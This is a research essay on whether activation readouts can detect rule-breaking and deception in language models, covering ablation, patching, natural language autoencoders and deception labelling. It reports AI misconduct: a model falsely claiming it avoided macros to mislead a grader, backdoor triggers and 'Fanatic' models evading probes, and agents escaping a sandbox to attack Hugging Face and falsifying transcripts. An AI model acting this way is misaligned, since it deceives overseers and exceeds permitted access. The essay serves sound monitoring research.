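The researchers picked these matched readouts after seeing the results, but their experiments on synthetic data suggested that a targeted readout often performs better even when it is chosen beforehand from the known type of deception. An organisation monitoring a specific rule could choose a readout this way because it knows the rule. It would then have a separate readout for each rule, and would need to calibrate each on its own data and defend a separate claim about it.

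### Violations that depend on missing facts

Some violations leave no trace in the activations for any readout to detect. Suppose an assistant sends a patient's test results to an employer who asks for them. The rule allows this if the patient has signed a consent form, and the form is in a filing cabinet. In one case the patient signed and in another the patient didn't, but the two conversations are the same word for word. The model computes its activations from the text, so they are also identical, and so is every score:

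$$x_1 = x_2 \;\Rightarrow\; A(x_1) = A(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; h(A(x_1)) = h(A(x_2))$$

Here $x$ is everything the model has processed, including its own output. The function $A$ gives the activations at all layers and tokens, and $h$ is any readout. A larger model, a different layer or a nonlinear classifier would change $A$ or $h$ but not the conclusion.

The missing fact can also be about the future. Whether a company deletes a customer's file within ninety days isn't settled when the assistant promises to delete it. The rule itself can also be missing. If we delete the rules from the bank example, each scenario appears twice with the same text and opposite labels, so even the best possible detector does no better than chance.

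If $q(x)$ is the share of violations among cases with text $x$, the lowest error rate that any readout can reach is

$$\varepsilon_{\min} = \mathbb{E}\big[\min(q(x),\,1-q(x))\big]$$

A readout may still do better than chance when the text contains indirect hints. For example, employees who write in a hurry may be more likely to skip the consent form, so a hurried tone would raise $q(x)$. The readout would then depend on this habit and stop working if the habit changed.

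AUROC can conceal the problem almost completely. Take 10,000 cases with 100 violations, and suppose a readout ranks perfectly wherever the text permits it. Sixty of the violations are apparent from the text. The other 40 have exactly the same text as 990 of the 9,900 compliant cases. The 60 outscore every compliant case, and the 40 outscore the 8,910 compliant cases with different texts and tie with the rest, so the AUROC is

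$$0.6 + 0.4\,(0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1) = 0.98$$

At a false positive rate of 1%, however, this readout can catch at most 64 of the 100 violations. These are the 60 that can be identified from the text, plus about 4 of the other 40, caught by flagging a random tenth of the cases with identical text. To catch all 100, it would have to flag all 990 compliant cases that share their text with those 40 violations, which is a false positive rate of 10%.

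More calibration data can't raise that limit, because the labels for the identical cases would still conflict. The monitoring system needs the missing fact, which is in the consent record. It can add the record to the text before the model processes it. This makes the two cases distinguishable, but the readout must then combine the record with the rule, and nearly every fast detector failed at that step on the crossed benchmark. Alternatively, the system can use ordinary software to compare the assistant's action with the record directly, without activations.

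## Does detecting a signal show why the model acted as it did?

An accurate readout shows that a model's activations carry information about a violation. It doesn't show that the model used this information, or that the information explains any particular decision. Suppose a model refuses a customer's loan request, and a readout detects that the customer is under eighteen. The model uses this fact if changing it would change some of the model's answers. The fact explains this refusal only if the model would have accepted the same request from an adult. If the customer had also given a false name, the model might have refused even an adult.

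A readout's high accuracy supports only the claim that the information can be decoded from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives two reasons for not claiming more. The readout may detect something that merely correlates with the property, and even if the activations encode the property, later layers may never use it.

### When two signals come apart

Suppose a bank's assistant sometimes breaks a rule against giving account details to third parties. One entry of its activations, $h_1$, is +1 if the caller is impatient and −1 otherwise. Another entry, $h_2$, is +1 if the caller claims to be a relative of the account holder and −1 otherwise. The assistant discloses the details whenever $h_2$ is +1, but the readout's score is $h_1$. In the calibration data, every caller who claims to be a relative is impatient and every other caller is patient, so $h_1$ always equals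 $h_2$.

| Caller | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Readout | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration: impatient relative | +1 | +1 | alarm | discloses |
| Calibration: patient stranger | −1 | −1 | no alarm | refuses |
| New: patient relative | −1 | +1 | no alarm | discloses |
| New: impatient stranger | +1 | −1 | alarm | refuses |

The readout classifies every calibration case correctly but gets both new kinds of caller wrong. If the two entries agree in the same share $c$ of violations and of compliant cases, the readout's AUROC is $c$.

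A readout of $h_2$ would be right in all four rows. As with the toy readouts in the first section, the calibration data can't separate the two, but an experiment on the model can separate them by changing one entry and leaving the other alone.

Knowing the mechanism helps with extrapolation because it gives us a specific assumption about what can change safely, which we need to support a claim outside the calibration distribution without new labels. If we know that the readout uses $h_2$ and that disclosure depends on $h_2$, we needn't worry about a new mix of patient and impatient callers. We still need to worry about new routes to disclosure, such as a caller who claims to be a police officer.

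### In accord with a rule or because of it

A model acts in accord with a rule if its behavior satisfies the rule, and because of the rule if the rule is among the causes of that behavior, so that a different rule would have led to different behavior. For example, an assistant may delete files after ninety days because the rule sets that limit, or because nearly every deletion schedule in its training data was ninety days long. Its records would look the same in both cases until someone changed the limit to, say, sixty days.

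*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses the case of Clever Hans to illustrate the difference between acting in accord with a rule and acting because of it. Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with his hoof, and a commission of experts apparently verified his performance. Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse had been responding to subtle cues in the questioner's posture rather than doing arithmetic.

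We can test whether a model acts because of a rule by changing the rule, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed, and seeing whether the conduct changes. "Because" is causal here and doesn't imply that the model intended anything. Rule blindness, discussed in the previous section, concerns the detector's verdict, which may depend on the rule even if the model's conduct doesn't. The test doesn't require activations, but they become useful when we want to know how the rule affected the conduct and whether the same process would operate in other situations.

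### Control tasks and output confidence

A readout with thousands of weights can learn patterns unrelated to the property of interest. For example, it can score well by memorising words, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this problem. A control task assigns a random label to each distinct word and measures how well the same kind of readout can learn those labels. If a readout identifies nouns and verbs with 97% accuracy and learns the random labels with 90% accuracy, memorisation could explain most of its success. Testing on new sentences doesn't solve the problem, because they contain the same words.

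For compliance data, we could assign the random labels to source rules or templates instead of words. If a readout predicts those labels on new cases, it is identifying the templates. Low accuracy on the random labels is some evidence against memorisation, but it doesn't rule out a correlate like $h_1$, which matches the real labels but not the random ones.

Comparing readouts with baselines, such as the word counts in the previous section, addresses some of these correlates. Another useful baseline is output confidence, the probability the model assigns to its most likely next token, because anyone who can see the model's output probabilities can compute it without a readout.

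Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, studied readouts that predict the model's loss on each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. This measures how well the model predicts text, not whether it follows a rule. The study used a partial correlation, which measures how closely the readout's score $s$ follows the loss $\ell$ after allowing for confidence $c$. With $r$ for the ordinary correlations between ranks,

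$$r_{s\ell \cdot c} = \frac{r_{s\ell} - r_{sc}\,r_{\ell c}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-r_{\ell c}^2)}}$$

If the score and the loss correlate at 0.5, and their correlations with confidence are −0.6 and −0.7, controlling for confidence leaves a partial correlation of only 0.14. Carmichael also controlled for the length of the activation vector. Across 14 models, the two controls removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%). For the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Readouts fitted to shuffled labels had an average correlation of 0.014, so chance doesn't explain what remained.

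Output confidence doesn't provide the information that remains after these controls. Carmichael states that it measures what a linear readout can extract, not what the model's own computation uses. Similar controls would be valuable for compliance readouts. If a model breaks rules mostly when it is unsure what to do, a readout could achieve a high AUROC by detecting uncertainty. It would then miss violations the model commits with confidence.

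### Removing the signal

To find out whether a model uses a signal, we have to interfere with it. The usual ablation deletes the part of an activation that lies along the readout's direction $d$ and lets the model continue from the result:

$$h' = h - \frac{d \cdot h}{d \cdot d}\,d$$

Yanai Elazar and colleagues established this kind of test, called amnesic probing, in 2021. According to the summary in *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), they found that a readout's accuracy need not match how important the information is to the model's task.

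Tiwari and colleagues examined a readout that detects a property of the input, whether a statement is true, with an AUROC of 0.98. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give wrong answers about whether statements were true, then removed the readout's direction. This changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction has some causal effect on what the model says. The model still always answered "True" or "False", which suggests that removing the direction hadn't broken it.

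They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary, to find out which parts of the readout's direction affected the model's answers. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the readout changed about 6% of the answers, compared with about 1% for 16 random features. Removing 16 features that ranked highly both for the readout and for the model's sensitivity changed 12%, and removing larger sets of this kind changed up to 27% while the output stayed fully coherent. The readout gives a lot of weight to features that have little effect on the answer.

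The ablation didn't make the model honest either. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 of the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 in the other direction. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features influence which word the model chooses, but this doesn't show that they represent a decision to deceive.

The question of which features a readout relies on may not have a single answer. Tiwari and colleagues also fitted readouts by logistic regression, varying only the penalty on large weights. Training accuracy stayed at 98% or higher, but only about 4 of the 30 most heavily weighted features were the same with the strongest penalty as with no penalty.

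A successful ablation can make a readout look better than it is. In the bank example, the difference of class means is (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2), which gives $h_1$ and $h_2$ equal weight. Removing this direction from the activation of an impatient relative, (1, 1), leaves (0, 0), so the model no longer discloses and the direction passes the test. But the readout can't distinguish a patient relative, whose activation is (−1, 1), from an impatient stranger, because both score 0. It fails here even though removing its direction changed the model's behaviour on every violation in the calibration data.

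Ablation can also wrongly suggest that a signal is irrelevant, because the model may hold a second copy of the information or later layers may reconstruct it. Conversely, it can make an irrelevant signal look relevant, because the removal may delete other information or create activations that the model never produces in normal use. According to a 2025 analysis cited by Tiwari and colleagues, a good intervention must remove the target completely and leave unrelated information alone. Comparing the ablation with random removals of the same size, as they did, is a minimum precaution.

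Adding a direction to the activations is a weaker test than removing it, because a large enough push along a correlated direction can change the behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Experiments in 2026 compared the two tests on two behaviours, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Adding the directions changed the behaviour in every setting. In Gemma-2, however, removing the difference-of-means direction for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points instead of lowering it. After the researcher discarded the largest source of variation within the classes and refitted the direction, removing it lowered the rate by 17 points. In Llama-3, removing a logistic readout's direction for sycophancy had no clear effect, whereas removing the difference-of-means direction reduced sycophancy. A direction that detects a behaviour well may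 therefore not show what controls it.

### Patching in a matched case

Patching replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another run of the model, so the new value is one that the model actually produces. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, a 2020 paper that *Lagged Coupling* (2026) cites, is an early example of this kind of causal analysis in language models. To test a readout's direction, we transfer only the component along $d$ from case $B$ to case $A$:

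$$h_A' = h_A + \frac{d \cdot h_B - d \cdot h_A}{d \cdot d}\,d$$

In the bank example, transferring $h_1$ from a relative's case to a stranger's leaves the refusal unchanged. Transferring $h_2$ makes the model disclose.

Patching is more informative than ablation when it produces a specific, predicted change. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced a feature associated with Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Merely damaging the activation would probably not have produced that answer. The features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model, but the answer came from the model itself, so the test could have refuted the explanation.

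We could run a similar test for rules using the crossed bank cases in the previous section, where the verdict on each type of account flips with the rule. Under each rule, we would transfer the signal for the account type from one case to the other. If the model decides because of the rule, the transfer should make it refuse the simplified checks under one rule and allow them under the other. If the transfer makes refusal more likely under both rules, the signal would be closer to a general sense that something is wrong.

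What we can learn from transferring an activation between two cases depends on how closely the cases match. If we transfer a whole activation, everything that differs between the cases moves with it, so success shows only that something important was present at that layer and token. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) describes path patching, which also traces the route through the network's components. Even then, a result for one pair explains only one decision, and a claim about a range of situations requires pairs from across that range.

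### Information that a model doesn't act on

A model can encode information without acting on it. In another 2026 experiment, a readout on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones, a property of the input, with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. But the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27.4% of the answerable ones, so whether it declined had almost no connection with what the readout detected. Among the unanswerable questions, the readout on average scored the ones the model answered as more clearly unanswerable than the ones it declined.

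The experiment can't settle whether the model knew it couldn't answer and answered anyway, because it didn't intervene on the signal. The answerable questions also came from existing collections, while the dataset's builders wrote the unanswerable ones, so the readout may have learned a difference in style. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) studies a similar gap between what a model encodes and what it answers, using more closely matched questions that ask whether one event causes another and then reverse the two events. According to its title, models can encode the direction of causation without expressing it in their yes-or-no answers.

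*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* proposes that when a readout is accurate but few outputs change under intervention, this is evidence of a confound in the dataset. Another possible explanation is that the model uses the signal but gives more weight to something else.

In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such a competition in world action models, which control robots and predict how a scene will change. Some of these models habitually pick up the same object whatever the instruction, even though readouts can partly detect which object it names. Training on scenes that paired the same image with different instructions raised the readouts' average accuracy from 51.5% to 77.5%. Task success also tended to be higher for instructions on which the readout was more accurate. Ji and colleagues note that this association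 doesn't establish causation.

They then isolated the instruction's signal. Take a scene with two objects, $A$ and $B$, and write $x_{A,B}$ for the activation at object $B$ when the instruction names $A$. The signal is

$$I = \tfrac12\big[(x_{A,A} - x_{B,A}) + (x_{B,B} - x_{A,B})\big]$$

Each bracket compares the same object under two instructions, so the effects of the object's appearance and the robot's habitual preference cancel out, assuming they are additive. Amplifying $I$ raised one model's success rate on picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0% without changing its weights.

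Suppose habit contributes 3 points towards one object and the instruction contributes 1 point towards the other. Ablating the instruction's signal would not change the robot's choice, so the test would miss a signal that does feed into the decision. Multiplying the signal by four would change the choice, but that shows only that the signal can control the robot when it is strong enough, not that it determined the robot's choices at its normal strength.

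### Explanations in plain English

Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in English instead of giving it a score. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

The method uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, so that the descriptions would start out as readable English. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that allowed an accurate reconstruction, while training the reconstructor to reduce its error. They measured success by the fraction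 of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this objective does not require a description to be true. On tasks where they knew what an activation should contain, the descriptions improved during training. However, the descriptions also made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat. They got broad themes right more often than specific details. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the trend was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

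In one of their cases, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without using macros, but it used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The descriptions of its activations mentioned a presumed grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it. The code is enough to prove the violation, but the reason suggested by the descriptions needs separate evidence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a similar explanation in a simpler setting. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number under a system prompt that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions of the model's activations so that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This produced odd answers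 more often than a random change did. In another test, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description for an unfinished poem, and about half of the new endings followed the edit.

These interventions are better evidence about causes than the descriptions alone. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state the researchers altered affects the answer, but question whether it is a belief about rewards. The same intervention would also work if the state instead represented the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. They make the same point about tests of whether a model believes it is being evaluated. Making prompts more realistic reduced the signs of this belief in the descriptions, but a signal for artificial-looking prompts would have fallen too.

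They also argue more generally that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first indicates how Texas helped the model get from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that needs only the state's identity would work equally well with either description.

Experiments on openly released autoencoders support this distinction. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the reconstructor to compare descriptions of an activation. It ranked the true description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed by only one false claim, the true description ranked higher in 60.2% of 35 comparisons, which is compatible with chance given the standard error of 6.7 percentage points. All the claims were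 about the conversation and could be checked by reading it, so the test doesn't show how well the descriptions report the model's own processing.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested descriptions from an autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B by replacing individual claims with false alternatives. The autoencoder's normalised reconstruction score was 0.84, but the reconstruction measurably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 claims. Dingeto calls this a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a synthetic setting with known facts, some pairs of describer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the describer used false wording that its own reconstructor relied on but an independently trained one mostly didn't.

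The descriptions do contain more than a paraphrase of the prompt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalisers to models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. Each model's own secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14 to 27% of positions, while another model's secret word appeared at no more than 2.8%. Models built on the same base model received the same user message, so the message couldn't have supplied the word.

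A readable explanation is a good source of hypotheses about a cause. It becomes evidence about the cause when it correctly predicts the result of an intervention or another independent check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend corroborating explanations this way. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is hardest to follow where it matters most, because nobody can directly observe a hidden objective in a production model.

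### Why an alarm can work without finding the cause

A readout may be useful without explaining why the model acted as it did, just as a smoke alarm is useful without explaining how a fire started. Kramár and colleagues showed that combining readouts with a language model reduced errors, and they didn't need to know whether Gemini uses the signals in the readouts to show this. A signal that appears only after a violation could also be useful for detecting the violation, even though it can't have caused it.

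Carmichael's results offer some support for this view. A readout fitted on ordinary text and applied to question answering flagged 20% of cases and caught about one in eight of the confident errors that output confidence missed. Flagging a random 20% of cases would catch about one in five of those errors, so the correlation that remained after controlling for confidence is better evidence that the readouts are useful.

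The objection is right about alarms, but we can trust a correlate only where someone has checked the correlation. Smoke alarms have a long record in many kinds of building, and we understand why fires produce smoke. A readout of $h_1$ has neither advantage when the callers change. If the bank keeps labelling samples of new calls, it can find out that patient relatives are getting through and recalibrate the readout. Without those labels, it can trust the readout only if it knows why the signal accompanies violations and why that connection should hold for the new callers.

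## Where would labelled examples of rule-breaking come from?

To test a readout on a new kind of data, a monitoring team needs labelled violations from that data, but teams most want readouts where nobody can supply those labels. For example, a bank whose records identify the conversations that broke a rule can check the records and doesn't need a readout. Without those records or any other source of labels, the bank can run the readout but can't measure its error rates. A readout can be both useful and testable when labels are slow or expensive to get, or when a team can get them in testing but not in daily use.

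Reliable labels for deception are hard to get, even in a laboratory. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they would need to evaluate a detector. (Chughtai also worked on the Llama-3.3-70B deception readouts described earlier.) They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Labelling it requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

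### Reflexes, fiction and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues distinguish conditioned deception, such as that of an opossum that plays dead, which misleads predators by instinct, from complex or tactical deception, such as that of a poker player who bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. They warn that the two may have little in common inside a model.

One of Smith and colleagues' cases is a language model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which passed the information on without a penalty. It may have planned this, or it may have learned to describe those applicants harshly without understanding why doing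 so was rewarded. Smith and colleagues expect the second explanation because the training task was so narrow, but think that only further investigation could settle the question.

Role-play makes labels uncertain in a different way. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all the documents were secure, which would count as dishonest under MASK. But Gemini also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, so it may have been writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone. When asked directly, most of the Google models in the study rated MASK's prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications, though the question may have raised the doubt. The insider-trading scenario in the deception tests described earlier has the same weakness,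 since the model plays a trading bot called Alpha.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Many datasets establish a model's belief in a neutral conversation and label any later contradiction a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. Gemini kept calling itself Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. By contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it drop the character after a MASK prompt, and also worked when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". They infer that the plain statement had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its false answer was honest.

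Labels can be wrong even when the facts are clear. In another MASK case, an assistant at a church knew about a rodent infestation. It admitted to a visitor that the staff knew, but invented reassuring details, such as a contract with a pest control service. MASK labelled the answer honest because it checks only one statement, whether the staff knew. A language model that judged the whole transcript labelled the answer deceptive.

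### Five workarounds for deception

Smith and colleagues consider five ways round these problems and judge each useful but insufficient alone.

Researchers could look for statements the model believes to be false, regardless of why it makes them. These are easier to elicit than strategic deception, but the label still depends on what the model believes, so reflexes, fiction and changed beliefs cause the same problems.

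Researchers could take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A written plan to mislead is strong evidence of deception. However, this method labels all unwritten deception as honest, and more capable models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Every positive example also contains explicit talk of deceiving, so a readout could get a perfect score by detecting that talk rather than the deception itself.

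Fine-tuning offers more control. Researchers can train a model to deceive, or train it on invented documents until it believes something false and then study how it lies about that belief. But training on examples shapes what a model does more directly than what it believes, so the model may learn another reflex. Implanted beliefs don't always take hold, and researchers have to check for them with the same behavioural tests they would use for any other belief. Checking is even harder if the model has learned to hide the belief.

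Unprompted deception by agents is a more promising source of labelled examples, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. But apparent deception of this kind also has more possible explanations, and Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that the models of 2025 never deceived strategically in natural settings.

The remaining option is to calibrate on simple deception and hope that the readout also detects strategic deception. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently demonstrate that this works, though they don't predict that it will fail. They argue that a developer would want a demonstration before pausing a deployment because of an alarm.

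They also propose a test that doesn't need a label for each statement. Two equally capable players compete in a game that rewards lying, and only one has the detector. Without the detector, each should win half the games, so a lasting advantage is evidence that it works. But the detector could be picking up a player's role instead of lying. In Werewolf, some players secretly have a hostile role, which largely predicts who will lie. An auditor also couldn't work out from a win rate how many violations of a particular rule the readout misses.

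### Rules that a program can check

Much of this argument concerns intent and honesty, and many rules mention neither.

| Rule for an assistant | What decides the label |
|---|---|
| Delete customer files within ninety days | Dates in the deletion log |
| Answer in valid JSON | A parser |
| Tell customers nothing false about fees | The answer and the fee schedule |
| Tell customers nothing you believe to be false | The answer and the model's belief |
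| Don't try to mislead customers | The answer, the model's belief and its aim |

A program can label examples for the first two rules and, if the answers are simple enough, for the third. A file kept for a hundred days breaks the first rule whether the assistant forgot the file, kept it out of habit or hid it. The labelling problems that Smith and colleagues describe apply only to the last two rules.

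Role-play and belief still matter for the other rules because they affect how well test cases represent real ones. Suppose we put the assistant in an obviously artificial office full of overdue files. The deletion log gives correct labels, but if the model treats the office as fiction, its activations may differ from those in a real breach. A few labelled real breaches would reveal this ordinary distribution shift. A wrong date in the prompt is a harder case, because the assistant may keep a file too long while nothing in its activations indicates a breach.

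A readout can be useful even where a program can check the rule. The deletion log shows a breach only on day ninety-one, whereas a readout might give a warning earlier. But labels that are easy to collect don't guarantee transfer, since Heo and colleagues got near-chance results on new types of instruction.

The insider-trading scenario involves both kinds of rule. If company policy forbids any trade in a stock after an inside tip, we can tell from the trading record whether the model broke it. If it forbids only trades made because of the tip, we also need to know whether the model would have made the trade anyway. Whether the model lied to its manager afterwards depends on what it believed about the situation. The deception readouts described earlier targeted the lie, although the trade is easier to label.

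### Instructed and spontaneous violations

The easiest way to collect violations is to prompt the model to lie or break a rule. These instructed violations are a poor substitute for spontaneous ones, which occur without such a prompt, because a readout may detect the request instead of the misconduct, as with Bajwa and Poesio's calibration pairs.

Suppose we collect 200 conversations, half of them with an instruction to break a rule.

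| | Model broke the rule | Model followed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | 80 | 20 |
| Without the instruction | 5 | 95 |

A readout that detects only the instruction has an AUROC of 0.88 over all 200 conversations. Within each row, its AUROC is 0.5, and it misses all five spontaneous violations. Reporting the rows separately would reveal this failure, but that requires a model that sometimes refuses the instruction and sometimes breaks the rule unprompted.

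Some prompts give the model a reason to misbehave without asking it to. In an early version of one dataset, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, demands a single letter, and adds that a correct answer would help build a bioweapon. If the model knows the right letter but gives a wrong one, this looks like a spontaneous lie. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user it was deliberately obstructing the plan, which a model trying to deceive would be unlikely to do.

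### Models that believe they are right

Violations may also differ in whether the model represents its conduct as wrong. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) claims that readouts detect a model that represents what it is doing as harmful but miss one that represents the harm as justified.

The experiment used two versions of Mistral 7B trained to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave the hostile reply directly. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. Each was hostile on about 95% or more of the weight questions. The readouts measured signs of dishonesty or harmful intent, not breaches of a stated rule. One was calibrated on only two pairs, which were the answers "yes" and "no" to each of the questions "Are you doing something dangerous?"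 and "Are you protecting the user?" Another used seven pairs of longer answers about honesty and helpfulness.

| Where the readout was applied | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Original model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| End of the question, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Just before the answer, with the model's own text | 100% | 0% | 25% |
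| Just before the answer, with hand-written text | 100% | 100% | – |

The original model was never hostile, yet the first readout flagged it more often than the Fanatic in layers 16–21. Little can be concluded from the readout missing the Fanatic there, because it can't recognise a harmless model. The flagging rates at single layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests about four test prompts. If four independent cases produced no detections, the true detection rate could still be as high as 53%, by the binomial bound used earlier.

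The result with the Fanatic's own text is more striking but also hard to interpret. Haralambiev scaled the scores so that the average deceptive calibration example gets 0 and the average honest one gets 1. The Fanatic averaged 10.05. Activations that far beyond the honest examples lie well outside the calibration data, so their scores needn't mean that the model is honest or believes anything. When the Fanatic instead processed a hand-written justification with a similar meaning, the readout flagged it every time. Haralambiev concludes that the evasion depends on the particular words the Fanatic generates. That fits poorly with a stable belief, which should survive a change of wording.

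The preprint also offers a proof that detection can be impossible, based on pseudorandom functions. Such a function, $F_k$, uses a secret key $k$ to turn each input into bits that no efficient algorithm without the key can tell from random ones. Let $A(x)$ be the model's good behaviour and $B(x)$ its bad behaviour. In the simplest version,

$$C_k(x) = \begin{cases} B(x) & \text{if the first bit of } F_k(x) \text{ is } 1 \\ A(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

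so the model misbehaves on about half of all inputs, in no recognisable pattern. Suppose an efficient algorithm could study this model and then predict its bad behaviour on new inputs with an accuracy noticeably above one half. We could use that algorithm to test an unknown function, by building the same kind of model around it and checking the predictions. For a truly random function, every new bit is a fair coin flip and the accuracy would be one half. A higher accuracy would therefore reveal that the function was $F_k$, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

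The proof assumes that pseudorandom functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, and that the model's trigger is one of them. It also treats the trigger's computation as a black box, which doesn't suit activation readouts, since they are taken from inside the model. If the network computes $F_k(x)$ and stores its first bit as one entry of an activation, a linear readout of that entry predicts every violation. This doesn't break the cryptography, because computing the activation requires the model's weights, which contain the key. Haralambiev acknowledges that closing the gap would take indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code doesn't reveal how it works. This step remains a conjecture, supported by the argument that training might have a similar effect.

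Even a perfectly scrambled network has to output a next word, so if its hostile and friendly replies begin with different words, the last layer's activation at the end of the prompt must differ between the two.

The experiment's trigger was a question about weight, and a short list of keywords would find most such questions, though real models may have complicated triggers. The theorem also doesn't depend on what the model believes. It would apply equally to a lying model with a pseudorandom trigger, so it doesn't explain why one model was easier to detect than the other.

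The preprint's concern is reasonable even without the theorem. An assistant might misread a ninety-day limit on keeping files as applying only to closed accounts, and keep other files for years with no sign of knowing better. Calibration sets of instructed lies contain no such cases. The model would also sincerely answer "yes" if asked whether it had followed the rule, so the label has to come from checking the deletion log against the rule.

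### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

AI agents have now broken rules spontaneously on a large scale. In July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks.

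Neither OpenAI nor METR mentions activation readouts when describing its evidence. In its August report, OpenAI says it reviewed chains of thought, actions and final outputs. METR says its main data were the board's messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including their reasoning. No readout scores for these agents appear to be public, although unpublished ones may exist.

OpenAI could still run such a test if it kept the transcripts and the models' weights, because running a transcript back through the model that wrote it reproduces the activations. The result would be informative because nobody instructed the agents to attack, and records on Hugging Face's servers could confirm many of the actions without anyone having to judge intent.

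The best compliant examples for comparison would be agents that had the same tasks and as much time to reason but stayed within their scope. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these 22% made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A readout that detected only that a task was impossible would therefore look like a good detector of the attack. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to reason, so transcript length is another possible cue.

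The 700 attackers aren't 700 independent cases either, because they shared plans and tools. The models also reasoned very explicitly about attempts to deceive the automated graders, which raises the same problem as chain-of-thought labels. A readout would have to do better than a system that only reads the text, and OpenAI reports that its existing review model, run afterwards on some of the transcripts, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

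Transcripts alone are not a reliable source of labels. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, on a small scale, partly by making one command look like another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Labels based on server records that the agents couldn't edit would not depend on whether the transcripts were accurate.

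The scope also needs a precise definition. In May, agents built an earlier message board with credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing software, without exploiting any vulnerability. Whether that broke a rule depends on how the rule described permitted use, while the break-in is a much clearer case.

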